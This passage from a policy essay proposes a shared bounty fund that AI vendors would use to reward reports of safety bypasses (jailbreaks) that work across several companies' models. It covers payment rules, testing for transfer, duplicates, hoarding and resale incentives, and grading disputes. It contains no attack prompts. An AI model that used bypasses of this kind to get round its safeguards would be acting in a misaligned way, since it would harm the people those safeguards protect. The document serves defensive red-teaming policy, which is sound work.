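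Rainer Böhme compared several market designs in 2006 and rated exploit derivatives highly. These are contracts that pay out if somebody breaks a product before a given date, so their price shows how secure traders think the product is. They seem a poor choice for bypasses, because anyone holding the contracts could profit by publishing a bypass.

Selling the report to vendors in an ordinary auction would be worse. Vendors couldn't judge its value without seeing the bypass, and once they had seen it, they wouldn't need to buy the report. The winner might also demand exclusive rights, which would leave its competitors' users exposed.

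A fixed prize is more practical. A coordinator could offer one for any bypass that works on at least three vendors' models, which would give finders a reason they lack today to look for bypasses that transfer. A pool seems the best of these designs for funding the prize, because it can raise enough money without legislation and gives the finder one set of rules.

### The Internet Bug Bounty

The Internet Bug Bounty is a long-running precedent for pooling reward money in software. It paid for reports of flaws in open-source projects, many of which have no money for rewards. "A number of leading software companies" funded it, according to an InfoWorld article quoted by Slashdot, and it had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012. That averages little more than $100,000 a year, which is less than the finder in the example needs for one report.

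According to its own rules, the Internet Bug Bounty started in 2013 and is crowdfunded. A stated aim is to let those who benefit from open-source software contribute "equitably", but the rules don't set a contribution for anyone. A company could rely on the same software as the funders and pay nothing. This may help explain why the fund stayed small, though companies may also have doubted that it was good value.

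The finder received 80% of each reward, and the open-source project received 20% for fixing the flaw. Finders had to report the flaw to the project first and could claim a reward only after the project had fixed it and published an advisory that credited them. Only the first person to report a flaw was eligible.

The fund paused in March 2026 because of a surge in AI-assisted discoveries, but promised to finish reviewing and paying for the reports it already had. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript code, had taken part since 2016 and stopped offering rewards because it has no budget of its own for them. Projects that depend on a shared fund can all lose their rewards at once. Separate bounties can also run out of money. TYPO3, an open-source system for managing websites, closed its bounty in September after using up its budget for 2026.

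The fund's record shows that companies will pay into a common bounty for more than a decade, but it is weaker evidence that AI vendors would. Its funders were paying to secure shared software, much of it maintained by volunteers, while AI vendors would be helping to fix their competitors' products.

Large AI vendors don't need a 20% share of the pool to pay for repairs, but the money could go to the coordinator for testing or to small companies that host open-weight models. The deduction would make the pool more expensive, since it would have to raise $187,500 for the finder to receive $150,000. With all four vendors contributing, that is still less than half of their expected losses. If A left, B, C and D would have to pay almost 94% of their expected losses, and one more departure would end the pool. Funding the coordinator separately would be safer.

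### Rules and the evidence for them

A pool with enough money could still pay for the wrong things. The table lists the main rules the pool would need, the behaviour each rule is meant to prevent, and what supports each rule.

| Rule | Behaviour it should prevent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator tests for transfer | Exaggerated reach, and extra harmful testing by finders | Reasoning; CERT/CC has reproduced a bypass itself |
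| Reach bonus based on the date of the report | Spreading the method to raise the reward | Reasoning alone |
| One reward per class of bypass | Splitting a finding into variants | Reasoning alone |
| Early duplicates share the reward | Rushed reports, and rivals publishing because they got nothing | 0DIN's practice, but no published results |
| Follow-on payment if the bypass works on a new model | Hoarding until a launch | Reasoning alone |
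| Half the reward held until the embargo ends | Selling twice | Brokers use instalments; untested for bypasses |
| Fixed prices and an independent grade | Under-grading by vendors | GitHub's practice for prices; finders' complaints about disputes |
| Outside appeals | Unfair rejection | Finders' complaints; the remedy is untested |

The best evidence is about the size of the reward, since Google received more valuable flaws after it raised its payments for them. The only test available for most of the rules is to work out how a dishonest finder or vendor would respond to them.

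### Proving that a bypass transfers

A finder should have to demonstrate the bypass on only one model, and the coordinator should test it on the others. This spares the finder from producing additional dangerous answers and prevents anyone from claiming that a bypass works on eight models after one lucky result on each.

The coordinator can also test a bypass while producing little harmful output. Antivirus companies have long had their products flag an agreed, harmless test file. AI vendors could agree on a fictional subject that all their safeguards block, and the coordinator would check whether the bypass gets the models to discuss it. Vendors might protect a fictional subject less carefully than a real one, so the coordinator would still need to ask a few questions about real harmful subjects before paying a large reward, and should delete the answers after grading them.

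*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty requires a problem to be reproducible at least half the time, and argues that this is far too strict because a terrorist group would need only one success. A bypass that works on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. A pool could therefore require one or more successes within a set number of attempts, and pay more for a bypass that works reliably.

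### Paying for reach

The reward could be $60,000 for a bypass that affects one vendor, plus $30,000 for each additional vendor, up to $150,000. The finder in the example would get the full $150,000. A flat bonus is easy to predict, but it won't always match the vendors' losses. A bypass that affected only C and D would earn $90,000, although they would lose $80,000 between them.

The coordinator should base the bonus on how many vendors' current models were vulnerable on the day the report arrived. If the bonus depended on how widely attackers later used the bypass, a finder could earn more by leaking it. A finder who publishes the method during the embargo should forfeit any money still owed.

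A finder might try to increase the count by including models that refuse very little. The coordinator could leave these out, as 0DIN does when it decides whether a bypass qualifies for its bounty. The coordinator should also count each vendor once, even if the bypass affects several of that vendor's models.

### One reward per class

The pool should pay once for each class of bypass. Rewording a prompt takes little effort, so paying for each wording would reward finders for sending the same discovery many times. In practice, two reports belong to the same class if a fix built from one also stops the bypass described in the other.

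A finder could exploit this test by reporting one variant, keeping another that the fix was unlikely to cover, and submitting it later as a new discovery. To discourage this, variants should be worth more in the original report. For example, the pool could add $20,000 for a useful set of variants submitted at the start but pay the same finder only $15,000 for them after the fix. A finder who waited would also risk someone else reporting them first. The finder could still have a friend submit the held-back variant and claim the full reward for a new class, and the coordinator would have trouble proving that the two were working together.

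The test would also give vendors a reason to make broad fixes. A vendor that blocked only the reported wording would leave the pool paying for one variant after another. If the pool charged that vendor for any repeat payments its narrow fix caused, the other members wouldn't have to cover them.

### Duplicate reports

Most bounties pay only the first finder, but 0DIN also pays some later ones. If it receives duplicate reports of a flaw graded medium or higher within seven days of the first report, the finders split the reward, with extra for the better report. For a low-graded flaw, the first finder gets the full amount, the second gets 50% and the third gets 20%.

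The low-severity rule would be easy to exploit in a programme with larger rewards. On a $500 bypass, a finder and two accomplices could collect $850 in total. 0DIN requires government-issued photo ID before it pays, which makes false accounts harder to use but doesn't stop friends from working together.

Splitting a fixed amount is safer for a large reward because accomplices can't increase the total. They can still reduce an honest rival's share, from a half to a quarter if the other finder recruits two friends, but this is a smaller problem than a payout that grows with each accomplice. A seven-day window gives a finder time to write a careful report and warn a vendor directly without worrying about losing the whole reward to a competitor.

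The coordinator could offer later finders of the same bypass a small fixed payment, perhaps $2,000, for joining the embargo. Their reports would also help measure how often bypasses are rediscovered.

### Hoarding until a new model launches

A bounty tied to one model can encourage finders to hold back a bypass until the next model launches. 0DIN accepts only flaws that affect the latest generation of models, so someone who finds a bypass shortly before a launch might wait to see whether it still works on the new models.

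A finder who waits for a launch before reporting a bypass risks somebody else reporting it first. At a hypothetical rediscovery rate of 2% a week, the chance of this happening within ten weeks is 18%, so the reward at launch would have to be about 22% higher to make up for the risk. A pool that is open all year and pays the same before and after a launch therefore gives most finders a reason to report at once.

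The reward could include a follow-on payment. The coordinator would test earlier bypasses on each new model, and if one still worked, the original finder would automatically receive, say, another 20% of the reward. The new model's vendor should pay this, because it had already received the report and had a chance to prevent the problem. An early report could then earn more over time, so the finder would have less to gain from keeping quiet.

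### Paying in two parts

The Internet Bug Bounty paid nothing until a project had released a fix and an advisory. If an AI pool did the same, one slow vendor could delay the finder's money for months. It would be fairer to pay half when the coordinator confirms the bypass and half when the embargo ends. The second payment should have a firm deadline, whether or not the vendors have finished their fixes.

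Holding back half the reward also makes it riskier to sell the bypass to someone else. Suppose $75,000 is outstanding and there is a 30% chance that the coordinator will discover a secret sale and withhold the money. The finder would lose $22,500 on average by selling, so has a financial reason to refuse any smaller offer. A determined government buyer could easily pay more, and the rule would then do little to prevent the sale.

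Brokers' use of instalments may help, because a finder who sold a bypass and then reported it would lose any payments due after the fix. The finder could still sell only to the broker, and no rule about reported bypasses can prevent that.

A second sale would be hard to prove, because misuse during the embargo might come from another person who found the bypass independently or from a leak at one of the vendors. The coordinator should withhold money only on strong evidence, such as long passages of the finder's exact wording in an attacker's requests, and should let the finder answer the accusation.

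A finder may also collect from a vendor's own bounty and then from the pool. This is harmless if the vendor's bounty payment counts towards its share of the pool. If A had already paid the finder $50,000, it would owe the pool another $25,000, and the finder's total would still be $150,000.

### Under-grading and appeals

A vendor that grades reports itself can save money by giving low grades. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* for its security bounty say that it grants awards "solely at our exclusive discretion". Similar discretion in a pool would invite disputes, because each member would want a lower bill. If a lower grade cut the example's reward from $150,000 to $75,000, A would save $37,500.

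Fixed annual contributions would remove most of this incentive. Vendors would pay in advance and unspent money would stay in the fund, so a low grade would not save them money that year. They might still hope that a run of low grades would reduce the next year's contributions, which is another reason the coordinator should set the grade.

Uncertain grading also weakens a reward. Gal-Or and colleagues show that when a severe flaw might be wrongly downgraded, finders treat the reward as smaller and put less effort into severe flaws. If finders had a 25% chance of getting nothing, a fund would have to advertise $200,000 to match the average payment of a guaranteed $150,000.

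Fixed prices would make rewards easier to predict. In July, GitHub replaced its reward ranges with one amount for each severity level, because the ranges left finders uncertain and made extra work for its staff. It can still add a bonus for exceptional work. Pending reports kept the old terms, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A pool should also promise to keep the old terms for pending reports, or its members could lower the price of a bypass after reading the report.

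Finders need a way to challenge the grade, the class or a ruling that their report is a duplicate. A panel with no financial ties to the members could hear one appeal per report and decide within two weeks. Vendors should also be able to appeal, since the coordinator might be too generous, particularly if its funding grew with the number of serious reports. Publishing how often the panel changed a decision, and in whose favour, would let outsiders judge whether the grading was fair.

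### Who should be eligible

0DIN excludes people who work for the affected vendor and anyone who helped create the flaw. A pool would need to exclude every member's staff from rewards, because an employee of one member might know about its unfixed bypasses and try them on a competitor's model. It should also exclude contractors who found the bypass during paid testing. Both groups should still be able to report without payment, or the pool would discourage the people most likely to notice that a bypass transfers.

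US sanctions prevent 0DIN from paying people in some countries, including Iran and North Korea. A coordinator under US law would face the same limit but might still be able to accept reports from people there.

It is less clear how many finders the pool should admit. Gal-Or and colleagues calculate that a private bounty should invite fewer experts than the expected number of attackers, about five for ten attackers and 50 for 100. With more competitors, each expert has a smaller chance of winning and so puts in less effort.

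In Maillart and colleagues' HackerOne data, extra participants brought in disproportionately many flaws, which supports using a larger group. The two results are compatible because the formula concerns a race to find one severe flaw, while the data cover flaws of every kind. But a pool covering many models would need people with different skills, which is a good reason to let anyone submit.

Open entry would bring in more weak reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) extends Gal-Or and colleagues' model to rules that screen them out. Such rules reduce the cost of checking reports but also exclude some valid discoveries, so they benefit vendors only under some conditions. This is a reason for the coordinator to rely first on automatic tests, which cost an honest newcomer nothing.
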